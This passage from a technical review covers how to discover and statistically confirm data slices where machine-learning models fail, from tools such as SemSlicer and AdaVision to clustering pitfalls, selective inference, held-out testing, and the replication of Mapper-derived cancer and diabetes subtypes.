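One remedy is to collect everything that fits the description, including the inputs the model got right, before calculating an error rate. In the zebra example, this would include the other 180 photographs. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool that does this for text.

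The user gives SemSlicer a dataset and a phrase, such as "Muslim". The tool turns the phrase into a yes-or-no question, with help from a language model or the user if needed. In the most accurate automatic version, a strong language model answers the question for eight sample texts, and a smaller, cheaper model uses those answers as examples to label every text in the dataset. This can find relevant texts that a keyword search would miss, such as a comment about Saudi Arabia that never mentions Islam.

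Yang and colleagues tested this version on 26 slices that researchers had already labelled in four datasets. A model was significantly less accurate than average on seven of them. SemSlicer identified all seven and wrongly flagged one other. Labelling 6,000 online comments for one slice cost about $1.70 with SemSlicer, compared with an estimated $432 with human workers.

The false alarm shows that a model can appear to fail on a slice because the wrong members were selected. A hate-speech classifier was 70.6% accurate on the true slice of comments about gay people, slightly better than its overall 69.4%, but only 63.8% accurate on the comments that SemSlicer selected. Many of SemSlicer's other selections were also imperfect, although some apparent mistakes were errors in the reference labels. Yang and colleagues inspected 40 comments that SemSlicer had supposedly included by mistake and judged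 that 24 did belong.

This is good evidence that a language model can check a given description cheaply, but it doesn't show that people reach better conclusions with SemSlicer, because the researchers supplied the descriptions. Only one outside researcher tried the tool, in a case study. This researcher asked for texts about gender, found that many of the results merely contained words like "she", and realised they wanted texts about power imbalance. Reading the full group can therefore also reveal that a description doesn't express what its author meant.

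For images, Zhang and colleagues' GH-ESD similarly checks each description against regions that the model got right as well as those it got wrong.

### Show the cases that don't fit

Johnson and colleagues suggest showing users counter-examples, meaning inputs that match the user's description but the model handled correctly. Existing tools tend to retrieve examples similar to the failures a user has already seen, which can reinforce a wrong idea. Several participants in the study asked to see more than the top 20 images, and one wanted other photographs from the dataset to check how good their description was.

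The team didn't test this proposal, and the supporting evidence comes from general psychology. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) reports an experiment on myside bias, the tendency to favour evidence for one's own view. Instructions to look for evidence both for and against a hypothesis reduced the bias from 50% to 27.5%. Counter-examples could plausibly help too, but the experiment didn't involve judging a model's errors.

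Counter-examples could also mislead users if shown alone. A model that fails on 60% of a group still gets 40% right, and someone who saw only those successes might abandon a correct description. A random sample of the whole group would avoid both problems.

### Let users test a description at once

Gao and colleagues' tool, AdaVision, lets a user type a description and immediately see how a model does on matching photographs from a collection of 5 billion. The user marks the model's answers as right or wrong. AdaVision then looks for more photographs like the failures, and a language model suggests new descriptions to try.

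In a study with 40 participants, people found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision as with a simpler version. Twelve people found at least two separate weaknesses with AdaVision, and one did with the simpler version. Both versions let people test a description immediately, so the comparison is evidence that the automatic suggestions and the search for similar failures help, but not that immediate testing does.

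A second experiment compared AdaVision's descriptions with captions that two programs had written for Domino's slices. For each description, the team collected 50 new matching photographs and measured how often two image classifiers failed:

| Source of the description | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| The object's name only | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, first captioning program | 8.6% | 20.4% |
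| Domino, second captioning program | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

These figures leave out captions that were nonsensical or didn't mention the right object, which made up 62% of the first program's captions and 33% of the second's. AdaVision's descriptions were clearly better, but immediate testing may not be the main reason. Domino had only 50 photographs of each object to search, so a classifier that was right 90% of the time made about five errors per object for it to cluster. AdaVision's users could search billions of photographs, and they wrote or approved the descriptions themselves.

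Even with AdaVision, ViT-H/14 handled more than 70% of the new photographs correctly. Because the tool steers each search towards earlier failures, users can see a much higher failure rate than that of the whole group, as in the zebra example. They need a fresh sample to estimate the true rate.

Retraining ViT-H/14 on 20 photographs matching each AdaVision description raised its accuracy on other matching photographs from 72.6% to 91.2%, without reducing its overall accuracy. But retraining on the same number of ordinary photographs of the same objects raised accuracy on the matching photographs to 82.5%, so about half the improvement didn't depend on the descriptions.

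More recent studies look at how people use such tools but provide little evidence about whether their conclusions are correct. In *Divisi*, Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) watched 13 data scientists explore a table of airline passengers. Divisi finds groups defined by rules, and users can change a rule and immediately see the new error rate. Because the tool applies each rule to the table's columns, the error rate covers every matching row it examines, not just the failures.

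One participant expected flight delays to be the main cause of dissatisfaction, then wrote a rule for long delays and found that they mattered less than other factors. Five of the 13 participants wondered whether some patterns were due to chance or misleading correlations, which they couldn't determine with Divisi. Sivaraman and colleagues didn't measure how many conclusions were right or compare Divisi with another tool.

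Chen and colleagues asked four practitioners to compare HiBug2 with its predecessor, and all four preferred HiBug2 for its coherence, coverage, usefulness and user experience. The questionnaire in *CLEAR* (2025), a user study of a tool for analysing language-model errors, asks participants how much they trust the tool's outputs. These ratings can't replace checking for correctness, because Johnson and colleagues' participants found PlaneSpot's slices easy to describe but got about half the descriptions wrong.

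In *WeAudit* (2025), all seven practitioners interviewed wanted interfaces that would help users form and test hypotheses about harmful behaviour in generative AI. *VISLIX* (2025) presents an interface for image models in which users test a hypothesis about a slice before deciding whether to keep it. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 students audited generative AI both with and without help from AI agents, the kind of comparison that Divisi's study lacked. However, the students were looking for failures themselves, not interpreting slices that an algorithm had already found.

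## How can a real failing group be told from one the search invented?

Most clustering algorithms return groups even when the data contain none. If points are spaced evenly along a line, k-means with k = 2 will still cut the line in half. A search for error slices may return inputs that don't form a separate group, or inputs on which the model fails no more often than on others.

A group's error rate matters more than how separate it is from the rest of the data. A model can fail on dark photographs even though brightness varies smoothly, and a clearly separate group of photographs can have an ordinary error rate. Most standard cluster checks measure only separation, and they can give a good score even when the data has no separate groups.

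### What no clustering algorithm can do

*Clustering - What Both Theoreticians and Practitioners are Doing Wrong* (2018) points out that the basic definition of clustering has two requirements that conflict when points lie along a line. Neighbouring points must share a cluster, which puts the whole line in one cluster. But members of a cluster should also be similar, and the two ends of the line are far apart.

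Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved a more general result about algorithms that take the distances between points and divide the points into groups. It concerns three properties that seem reasonable:

- **Scale invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same positive number doesn't change the groups.
- **Richness:** for every possible division of the points, some set of distances produces it.
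- **Consistency:** the groups stay the same if points in the same group move closer together and points in different groups move farther apart.

No algorithm has all three properties. Richness means that the algorithm puts every point in its own group for some set of distances D, and puts all the points in one group for another set D′. If we multiply D′ by a number large enough that every distance exceeds the matching one in D, the points still form one group by scale invariance. But compared with D, points in different groups have only moved apart, so by consistency every point should still be in its own group, which is a contradiction.

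Practical algorithms therefore lack at least one property. K-means with a fixed k isn't rich, because it can't return any other number of groups. Linking all points within a fixed distance isn't scale-invariant, because the links disappear when the distances grow. The analyst has to choose the number of groups or the linking distance, which is one reason Mapper graphs change so much with their settings.

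Ackerman and Ben-David (2008) reply in *Measures of Clustering Quality* that the contradiction comes largely from how Kleinberg expressed consistency. If six clear groups of data move apart until they form three distant pairs, the six groups are as good as before, but three groups may now be better, so an algorithm should be allowed to switch to three.

They apply the axioms to scores for a given clustering instead. Consistency then means only that such a move must not make the clustering's score worse, and all three axioms can hold together. One score that satisfies them divides each point's distance to the nearest cluster centre by its distance to the second nearest and averages the results, so lower is better. But a good score doesn't prove that the groups are real. The two halves of an evenly filled line score about 0.29, so points are on average less than a third as far from their own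 centre as from the other one.

*Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (2026) avoids the contradiction by returning a tree of nested groups. An analyst who wants a single list of slices still has to decide where to cut the tree.

von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering: Science or Art?*, argue that nobody can judge a clustering without knowing its purpose. For example, a clothing company can usefully divide its customers into three sizes even though their heights have no gaps. The purpose of slice discovery is to predict which new inputs a model will get wrong, so the relevant test is whether a group's high error rate holds up on new inputs.

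### How the usual scores approve a false grouping

Analysts often rely on silhouette scores, information criteria or stability checks to judge whether groups are real. But if 1,000 points are spaced evenly between 0 and 1, splitting them in half can pass all three, even though the data has no separate groups.

The silhouette coefficient of a point is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the point's average distance to the other members of its group, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1. For a point at 0.25, a is 0.125 and b is 0.5, so s is 0.75. The average over the whole line is about 0.63. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.5 is reasonable evidence of structure.

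The coefficient also can't be used to select a single group, because calculating b requires a second group. When Konforti and colleagues chose numbers of slices this way, they tried values from 2 to 20.

An information criterion can choose a single group. The Bayesian information criterion, which PlaneSpot uses, is

BIC = m ln n − 2 ln L

where m is the number of fitted parameters, n is the number of points and L measures how well the model fits. Lower is better. But with a Gaussian mixture, the criterion only compares different numbers of bell-shaped clouds, and an evenly filled line isn't bell-shaped. Moving from one cloud to two adds three parameters, which costs about 21, but the better fit is worth about 150. The criterion therefore prefers two groups, and more data would make the preference stronger. A single curved or lopsided group can cause the same mistake.

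Stability checks repeat the clustering on new samples and measure how much the groups change. Von Luxburg and Ben-David argue in *Towards a Statistical Theory of Clustering* that a clustering should show the structure of the underlying data and not accidents of sampling. A stability check can detect such accidents, but it can miss groups that exist only because the analyst asked for them. For example, if the points are spread evenly along a line and the analyst asks for two groups, every sample gives a cut near the middle. The cuts from two samples of 1,000 points would typically differ by only 1% of the line's length.

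A clustering score is more informative when compared with the score for data without groups. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes ClusterDE, a tool for gene data that generates artificial data with one cluster and repeats the whole analysis on them. If the artificial data also reach a silhouette of 0.63, the same score on the real data is weak evidence of separate groups. For the comparison to be reliable, the artificial data must resemble the real data in everything except the groups.

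### Two-dimensional maps

PlaneSpot clusters inputs partly by their positions on a two-dimensional map, and GEORGE can too. Biologists have studied the risks of such maps because they often use UMAP and a similar technique, t-SNE, to display cells by gene activity.

Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest in the full data. They used the Jaccard distance, which is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they share nothing. The average distance was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, the two sets share about 14 of their 30 neighbours.

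Some distortion is unavoidable. For example, four points on a flat map can't all be the same distance from one another. Chari and Pachter calculate that keeping all the distances among 10,000 cells accurate to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions. That figure comes from a general result about any set of points, so data that vary in only a few directions may need far fewer.

They also used a map that UMAP had fitted to real cells to place points drawn from a uniform distribution. The points took on a structure like that of the cells. So new inputs falling into the same islands on an old map doesn't confirm that the islands are real.

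Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reply in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* that the maps still preserve useful information. In three datasets, a cell's neighbours on the map identified its type with over 90% accuracy, even though fewer than 40% of them were among its nearest neighbours in the full data. Many of the remaining map neighbours were evidently similar cells. The original cell types came from clustering, which could have favoured the maps, but simulated data with known types led to the same conclusion.

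Lause and colleagues recommend the maps for forming hypotheses, while Chari and Pachter consider them counterproductive even for that. But Lause and colleagues advise against using the maps for quantitative analysis, including clustering the points on them. They found that the same cell types had a much higher silhouette coefficient on the map than in the full data, so one computed on a map can greatly overstate how separate the groups are. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* warns that these maps can also exaggerate differences between clusters and suggest paths between them that don't exist.

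### Double dipping

Double dipping means using the same data to form groups and to test whether they differ. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) explains that clustering forces the groups apart, so the later test may only detect the separation the algorithm created. On the evenly filled line, the lower half has an average position of 0.25 and the upper half 0.75. With 500 points in each half, the difference is about 55 standard errors, which would look like overwhelming evidence of two groups in an ordinary test.

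Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, demonstrated the problem on 600 immune cells of one type. They divided the cells into three clusters using hierarchical clustering, which starts with every cell on its own and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. An ordinary test gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every pair of clusters, although the cells had no known subgroups.

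Their selective test allows for the clustering. It considers only datasets from which the algorithm would have formed the same two clusters, and calculates how often the difference between them would be this large by chance:

p = P(φ ≥ observed distance | φ is in S)

Here φ is the distance between the two cluster averages, and S is the set of distances at which the algorithm would still return the same clusters. To find S, the analyst imagines pushing the two clusters together or pulling them apart while everything else stays fixed.

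In one illustration, the observed distance between clusters was 4, and the algorithm would have found the same clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more. Suppose chance would produce a distance of at least 4 in one dataset in 10,000, and at least 2.8 in one in 2,000. The ordinary p-value is 0.0001. The selective p-value counts only the datasets where the distance is at least 2.8, so it is 0.0001 / 0.0005 = 0.2. For the three pairs of immune-cell clusters, the selective p-values were 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. For a mixture of three real cell types, all the selective p-values were below 10⁻²⁷.

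The test assumes that the observations are independent and normally distributed, with a known variance. In practice, analysts have to estimate the variance, and an estimate that is too low can produce false positives. The test can also miss real differences. When Gao, Bien and Witten clustered penguins by bill and flipper length, the test correctly found no significant difference between two clusters of the same species, but it detected only two of five differences between clusters of different species.

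Other researchers have extended the approach. Chen and Witten (2022) adapted it to k-means in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) adds randomness to the clustering, and *Statistical Testing Framework for Clustering Pipelines by Selective Inference* (2026) also accounts for removing outliers and selecting features before clustering.

These tests are of limited use for error slices. A neural network's embeddings may be far from normally distributed. More importantly, a significant result would show that two clusters have different average embeddings, not that the model fails more often on one of them.

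### Why splitting the sample works for errors but not for clusters

The ordinary test can produce far too many false positives even when researchers try to avoid double dipping by forming clusters from half the data and testing them on the other half. Gao, Bien and Witten found this in simulated data with no groups, where they assigned each point in the second half to a cluster using nearby points in the first half.

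On the line, for example, if the first half of the data gives a cut at 0.5, the new points below the cut will average about 0.25 and those above it about 0.75. The groups must differ in position because the new points are assigned to them by position.

Data thinning avoids this by splitting each measurement instead of the sample. In its simplest form, the analyst generates random noise E with the same variance as the noise in the measurement X, then clusters X + E and tests X − E. The covariance of the two copies is the variance of X minus the variance of E, which is zero, so the copies are independent if the data are normal. But the clusters come from the noisy copy, so the test doesn't apply to clusters found in the original data, as *Exact Selective Inference for Spectral Clustering via Piecewise-Constant Graph Perturbation* (2026) points out. *Testing hypotheses via orthogonalization*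 (2026) extends the idea of splitting each value to datasets of counts with many zeros.

Splitting the sample in half does work for testing error rates. A new input's position determines its cluster, but not whether the model gets it wrong. If the model is equally error-prone everywhere, a cluster with a high error rate in the first half will have an average one in the second.

### One hundred clusters and no weakness

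Suppose a model has a 10% chance of getting any input wrong, and 5,000 inputs fall at random into 100 clusters of 50. Each cluster has five errors on average. The chance of exactly k errors is

P(k) = C(50, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

Adding this up from k = 11 gives 0.94%. So on average, about one of the 100 clusters will have 11 or more errors, an error rate of at least 22%, even though the model has no weakness. The chance that at least one cluster looks this bad is about 61%.

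Now suppose the analyst keeps that cluster's boundaries and collects 50 new inputs that fall inside them. The old errors don't affect the new ones, so the cluster again has five errors on average and only a 0.94% chance of 11 or more errors, as before.

A real slice wouldn't always repeat it either:

| Errors on 50 new inputs | Chance if the true error rate is 10% | Chance if it is 22% |
|---|---|---|
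| 10 or more | 2.5% | 69% |
| 11 or more | 0.9% | 55% |
| 13 or more | 0.1% | 30% |

An analyst who tests one cluster at the usual 5% level needs at least 10 errors to confirm a failing group, because chance alone produces nine or more 5.8% of the time.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, saw the same kind of collapse in real data. They searched half of their data for properties of benchmark questions associated with a language model's errors. One property had a gap of 36 percentage points in that half but only 5 points in the other half. Its p-value in the first half was 0.008 on its own and 0.28 after correcting for the 34 properties they had tried.

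### A procedure for confirming a slice

The calculation above leads to a procedure that works with any search method:

1. Set aside held-out data before the search begins. Keep related inputs together, such as X-rays of the same patient or variations on one question, so that near-copies don't end up on both sides.
2. Run the search on the remaining data. Turn each promising slice into a fixed rule, including the cut-off for membership, and choose the smallest error gap worth acting on.
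3. Apply the rule to the held-out inputs without using their labels, the model's predictions or the losses.
4. Compare the error rate of the slice's members with that of the other held-out inputs.
5. Correct for the number of slices tested on the held-out data.
6. Don't adjust a slice that fails and test it again on the same data.

For reasonably large groups, the fourth step can use

z = (e_in − e_out) / √[e(1 − e)(1/n_in + 1/n_out)]

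where e_in and e_out are the error rates inside and outside the slice, e is the overall rate, and n_in and n_out are the numbers of inputs. Suppose the model gets 44 of 200 inputs wrong inside the slice and 180 of 1,800 outside it. The gap is 12 points and z is about 5.1, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But the 95% margin of error on the gap is about six points, so the true gap could still be smaller than the ten points that *Domino* required in its benchmark.

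For small groups, the analyst can shuffle the errors among the held-out inputs many times and count how often the shuffled errors produce a gap at least as large as the real one.

The simplest correction for multiple tests, Bonferroni's, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. If slices are tested on held-out data, only those slices count toward that number. In the example with 100 clusters, an analyst who used the original data would have to correct for 100 tests, and a cluster would need 14 errors to pass. If the analyst tests just one cluster on new inputs, 10 errors are enough. If the analyst tests 20 clusters on new inputs, each needs 13 errors, and a real slice with an error rate of 22% would pass only 30% of the time. With 200 new inputs per cluster instead of 50, it would pass more than 95% of the time.

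The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict than Bonferroni's, because it limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, instead of the chance of any false finding. For a limit of q, it sorts the p-values of L slices from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times q/L, and accepts every slice up to that point. Suppose ten slices have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.021 and seven values above 0.1. With q = 0.10, the first three thresholds are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, so three slices pass. Bonferroni's threshold at the 5% level is 0.005, so only the first slice passes. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee requires p-values that are independent or related in certain ways. Slices often overlap, which can make their p-values dependent, and a stricter variant, Benjamini–Yekutieli, allows for any kind of dependence.

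*SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) uses that variant to search tables for groups on which a model has an unusually low AUC. It searches one part of the data, then uses another part to test each group by comparing it with 1,000 random sets of the same size and class balance. A plain search for the lowest AUC mostly found tiny groups. In a set of census records, the top five averaged 27 people and had an AUC 0.92 below the overall figure, but none passed the test. Across the five datasets in the paper's main comparison, one of the 25 top groups passed.

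When Siegl and colleagues also rewarded size and class balance, the top five groups in the census records averaged 6,492 people. Their AUC was 0.06 below the overall figure, and all five passed, as did 77 of the top 100. The largest gaps were therefore the least reliable, as one would expect if many came from chance variation in small groups.

### Keep the errors out of the slicing function

Yu and colleagues let a slicing function use an input's true label, and Domino's mixture also uses the model's prediction. This information helps with the search but invalidates confirming a group on new data, because a rule that can compare the label with the prediction can select only the model's errors. The group it selects would then have a 100% error rate in any new sample.

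A weaker bias toward errors is harder to notice. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 new inputs wrong, with no pattern, and a rule selects 30% of the errors and 10% of the correct answers. The slice contains 30 errors and 90 correct answers, so its error rate is 25%, compared with 10% overall. The same thing would happen with every new sample, so the slice would keep passing the test even though the model has no weakness.

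With Domino, the analyst can set γ to 0 after the search, so that only the embedding determines which slice a new input joins. If the slice's error rate then falls to the average, the original slice was probably just a collection of errors. With Mapper, the analyst can use classifiers like those Carlsson and colleagues trained for their corrections.

Some slices lie within one class, such as X-rays that show a collapsed lung. The analyst can use the label to select that class, but must then compare the slice's error rate with that of the rest of the class. If a model misses 20% of collapsed lungs and raises false alarms on 5% of other X-rays, even a random group of collapsed-lung X-rays will usually have a higher error rate than the rest of the data.

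Within a class, the prediction alone determines which inputs are errors. For example, every collapsed lung that the model classifies as negative is a miss. The model's own features largely determine its prediction, so a cluster built from them may just contain inputs on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Its high error rate would recur on new inputs but wouldn't point to a weakness that can be named. A safer test is to select the new inputs using a description of the slice, as SemSlicer does for text.

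### When a slice isn't confirmed

A slice can fail the test because the held-out set is too small. Repantis and colleagues measured this for their procedure, JANUS, which starts from a fixed list of yes-or-no properties. It shuffles each property's answers among the examples to create decoys, then uses the decoys to set a threshold for the real properties. A property that passes must then show a gap of at least ten points in the same direction on held-out data.

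With 75 to 80 examples in each half, JANUS confirmed a simulated gap of 15 points less than 10% of the time. The gap had to be about 36 points for JANUS to confirm it 80% of the time. JANUS confirmed nothing in the search on real benchmark questions, but with so few examples it could have missed serious weaknesses in the model.

JANUS also produced false alarms. Repantis and colleagues shuffled the model's errors so that every finding would be false. In their largest search, with 41 properties, at least one finding passed the decoy threshold in 23% of runs, and at least one also passed the held-out check in 8.5%. With Benjamini–Hochberg in place of the decoys, these figures were 4.6% and 1.4%. The held-out check reduced false alarms for both methods, but it requires a minimum gap rather than a significance test. With 60 held-out examples in two equal groups and an overall error rate of 50%,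 chance alone produces a gap of at least ten points in a given direction about a quarter of the time.

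## Did the patient subtypes found by these methods hold up?

Medical researchers who divide patients with one diagnosis into subtypes also have to tell real groups from invented ones. They hope each subtype will have its own cause, outlook or best treatment. Their motive is similar to that of slice discovery. Skaf and Laubenbacher (2022) point out in *Topological data analysis in biomedicine* that a risk score fitted to a whole population can be very inaccurate for patients far from the average.

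Other teams have tested some of these subtypes, with mixed results. The best-known breast cancer group found with Mapper has passed only a partial check. A set of diabetes subtypes found with k-means reappeared in several cohorts (groups of patients whom researchers follow over time), but simple measurements predicted outcomes about as well as the subtypes did, or better. A set of depression subtypes did not hold up when compared with data that had no groups.

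### The breast cancer group that made Mapper known

Mapper drew wide attention after Nicolau, Levine and Carlsson (2011) used it to find a small group of breast cancer patients, none of whom had died. They analysed gene activity in 295 tumours from Dutch patients and reported the group in *Topology based data analysis identifies a subgroup of breast cancers*.

They first compared each tumour with normal breast tissue, splitting its gene activity into a part that normal tissue could account for and a remainder. They kept only the remainder, and only the genes that deviated noticeably, which left 262 genes according to *The Mapper Algorithm and its Application*, a set of seminar slides on the study. The filter measured how far a tumour was from normal:

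f = (Σ |gᵣ|ᵖ)^(k/p)

Here gᵣ is the deviation of gene r, and the analyst chooses p and k. The slides show the graph for p = 2 and k = 4, so the filter is the ordinary distance from normal tissue raised to the fourth power. The power matters because Mapper divides the filter's range into intervals, and a high power spreads out the most abnormal tumours and crowds the others together. For example, tumours at distances of 10, 20 and 30 are evenly spaced, but their fourth powers are 10,000, 160,000 and 810,000.

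Within each interval, Mapper clustered the tumours by the correlation between their gene profiles. Correlation depends on the pattern of the deviations and not on their overall strength, so the filter and the clustering used different information.

In the graph, the tumours most like normal tissue were at one end, and the most abnormal ones formed two arms. One arm had low activity of the oestrogen receptor gene. The tip of the other contained 22 tumours, or 7.5% of the total, with high activity of that gene and of c-MYB, a gene that helps control other genes. All 22 patients had survived, and none of their cancers had spread. Nicolau and colleagues called the group c-MYB+ and described it as "invisible to cluster methods". Hierarchical clustering had scattered the 22 tumours among several clusters.

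Survival data weren't used to build the graph, so survival was a fairer test of the group than any difference in gene activity would have been. But the test wasn't fully independent. The slides list five values of p and ten of k, giving 50 possible filters, and the researchers could check survival in any part of a graph before deciding what to report.

The group is also so small that, even with no deaths among its 22 patients, the true death rate could be as high as about 13%. How surprising it is to see no deaths depends on which patients the group is compared with. If a quarter of all the patients had died, a random group of 22 would have no deaths about once in 560 tries. If only a tenth of patients with similar oestrogen-receptor-positive tumours had died, a random group of 22 of them would have no deaths about once in ten tries.

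### Has anyone found the group again?

The most direct check is in the textbook chapter *Cancer Genomics*, which uses 960 tumours from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large American collection. It selected the 32 tumours with more than double the usual activity of DNALI1 and C9ORF116, two of the most active genes in the original group, but didn't rebuild the graph. These patients had excellent survival (p = 0.011), and none of their tumours had mutations in TP53, a gene that normally suppresses tumours.

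This is real support, because the selection used a simple rule, new patients and no information about survival. However, the rule selected only 3.3% of the tumours, less than half the original share, and didn't use c-MYB. TCGA also followed most of its patients for only a few years, which is short for a type of breast cancer that can return after ten years.

The check doesn't show that the patients form a separate group either. Two genes could predict survival along a continuous scale, and a cut-off near the top would select patients who do well. The c-MYB+ group might be the far end of that scale, since high c-MYB activity alone was associated with longer survival in 147 tumours from the Netherlands Cancer Institute, including among luminal tumours, the most common kind. The institute also supplied the original 295 tumours.

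Mathews, Nadeem and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable PAM50 reclassification exhibits survival advantage*, used Nicolau's method again, and Levine was an author of both papers. This time the aim was to improve PAM50, a 50-gene test that sorts breast tumours into five standard subtypes. Their filter was the average activity of five genes typical of luminal cells, which line the milk ducts, minus the average activity of eight genes typical of basal cells, which lie beneath them.

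They built the graph from 1,904 tumours in METABRIC, a British and Canadian collection, and derived seven classes from it. The class with the best survival, "Myo/Luminal", did significantly better than the nearest PAM50 subtype, "Normal-like", both in METABRIC (p = 0.003) and among 1,082 TCGA patients (p = 0.023). The TCGA result is a good test because those patients weren't used to derive the classes.

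The Myo/Luminal class doesn't replicate the c-MYB+ group, though. The 50 genes don't include c-MYB, DNALI1 or C9ORF116. The c-MYB+ tumours were also the least like normal tissue, while the Myo/Luminal class most resembles the Normal-like subtype. Many researchers suspect that this subtype partly reflects healthy tissue in the sample. Mathews and colleagues argue against that explanation because all their classes resembled some mixture of normal breast cells.

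Mathews and colleagues' classes are slightly tighter than the PAM50 subtypes. The silhouette coefficient was 0.15 for their luminal class, about 0.04 for its PAM50 counterpart, and 0.04 for their Myo/Luminal class. Values this close to zero mean that neighbouring classes blend into each other. A single gene, TP63, identified 83% of the Myo/Luminal tumours and correctly excluded 81% of the others. They calculated a continuous score for each class and assigned each tumour to the class with the highest score, but they didn't test whether the classes predicted survival better than the scores.

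### Two newer breast cancer searches

A new cohort can give a subgroup less support than it seems to, and one example is the search in *A novel method for subgroup discovery in precision medicine* (Loughrey, Maguire and colleagues, 2025). The program used there was meant to remove the need to choose Mapper's settings by hand. It generates random filters, each a weighted sum of gene activities, and tries every filter with 88 combinations of interval number and overlap. It stops when it finds a statistically significant "hotspot", a connected part of the graph with an unusually high or low rate of some outcome.

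Loughrey and colleagues ran their program on 1,429 METABRIC patients with oestrogen-receptor-positive tumours, looking for groups with a high rate of relapse within ten years. It found a hotspot of 39 patients, who had a 41% chance of staying relapse-free for ten years, compared with 65% for the rest (p = 0.006). Four standard ways of choosing the filter produced no hotspot. They take this as a sign that their search is useful, but it also means the group appeared only after a search designed to find one.

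They then applied the same filter to 790 TCGA patients. The gap shrank from 24 points to 5. In the hotspot, 54% of patients were expected to stay free of relapse, compared with 59% of the others. The p-value was 0.04, but it was the smallest from a second search through the 88 combinations. If only 17 of these were independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about half the time.

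The second search also used relapse to choose the group. A part of the graph counted as a hotspot only if its patients relapsed more often than the other patients, so any hotspot in TCGA was bound to look worse.

The gene activity is better evidence that the two groups are related. The TCGA hotspot was the part of the graph most similar to the original group, and 694 genes distinguished both hotspots from other tumours. If the team had tested about 20,000 genes in each cohort, about 310 would have overlapped by chance. So the two groups probably share some biology, but the evidence that they share a poor outlook is weak.

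The other 2025 study, *Topological Data Analysis Reveals a Subgroup of Luminal B Breast Cancer* by Rostami, Fooshee and colleagues, divided luminal B tumours, one of the standard subtypes. They first built a graph of TCGA tumours in which luminal A and luminal B were mixed. When they added the activity of ERBB2 as a second filter, some luminal B tumours moved to a separate branch with high levels of HER2, a growth-related protein, while those with low levels stayed among the luminal A tumours.

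This split largely follows from the choice of filter. ERBB2 is the gene for HER2, so sorting tumours by ERBB2 activity will tend to separate high-HER2 tumours from low-HER2 ones. Rostami and colleagues had also found ERBB2 by looking for the genes most active in tumours that scored high on a standard HER2 test, so it is hard to accept their description of the result as free of prior information.

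The study then separated luminal A from the remaining luminal B tumours using only ERBB2, the gene for HER2, and GRB7, whose activity closely follows that of ERBB2. But the paper defines luminal B as HER2-positive and luminal A as HER2-negative, so this mostly recovers the definition, and doctors can measure HER2 directly. The distinction between high and low HER2 may still matter for treatment, since some newer drugs also work on tumours with low levels. The study reports no test in a second cohort and no comparison of survival.

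Mapper can recover real tumour types when they are distinct enough. *Cancer Genomics* describes a Mapper graph of 512 lower-grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, based on their gene activity. One group in the graph had mutations in IDH1, CIC and NOTCH1, another in IDH1 and TP53, and a third in EGFR and PTEN. These groups match the three types that doctors already recognise, which differ in outlook. The mutations weren't used to build the graph, so the match is strong evidence that the groups are real, although it is easier to recognise groups that are already known.

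### Three diabetes subgroups from hospital records

Mapper's best-known result outside cancer concerns type 2 diabetes. In *Identification of type 2 diabetes subgroups through topological analysis of patient similarity*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2015) used health records and genetic data from 11,210 patients of Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York. They built a graph that connected patients with similar clinical records and found three subgroups among 2,551 people with type 2 diabetes:

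- The first had high rates of kidney and eye damage, which are common complications of diabetes.
- The second had high rates of cancer and cardiovascular disease.
- The third had high rates of cardiovascular disease, neurological disease, allergies and HIV infection.

The differences in illness are weak evidence for separate kinds of diabetes. Kidney damage, for example, changes the results of routine blood tests, so patients grouped by their clinical records will probably differ in kidney disease too. Some of the other illnesses, such as HIV infection, may be conditions separate from diabetes that also alter a patient's record.

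Li, Cheng and colleagues therefore also offered genetic evidence. They found genetic variants associated specifically with each subgroup: 1,279 variants in 425 genes for the first, 1,227 in 322 genes for the second, and 1,338 in 437 genes for the third. Many of these genes had known links to the illnesses common in the same subgroup.

Genes are a sensible choice for this test because they don't change when a patient becomes ill or starts treatment. But if researchers test 500,000 variants and accept p-values below 0.002, they should expect about 1,000 associations by chance, so a large count is weaker evidence than it seems. Mount Sinai's patients also have very diverse ancestry, and many harmless variants are more common in some populations than in others. If the subgroups differ in ancestry, they will differ in those variants even if their diabetes is the same. Analysts can adjust for ancestry,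 but a new cohort with a different mix of patients would be a better check.

The study didn't reproduce the three subgroups in patients from another hospital system, which would be hard because other hospitals order different tests and record them differently. In 2025, Loughrey and colleagues still listed the subgroups among Mapper's successes, citing the original result rather than a replication.

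### Diabetes clusters that reappeared

Ahlqvist, Storm and colleagues (2018) used a much simpler approach in *Novel subgroups of adult-onset diabetes and their association with outcomes*. They studied 8,980 newly diagnosed patients in southern Sweden, using six measurements: age at diagnosis, body mass index, long-term blood sugar, estimates of insulin production and insulin resistance, and antibodies that show the immune system is attacking the pancreas. Patients with the antibodies formed one group, and k-means divided the others into four:

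| Cluster | Share of patients | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Severe autoimmune | 6.4% | Antibodies present, low insulin production |
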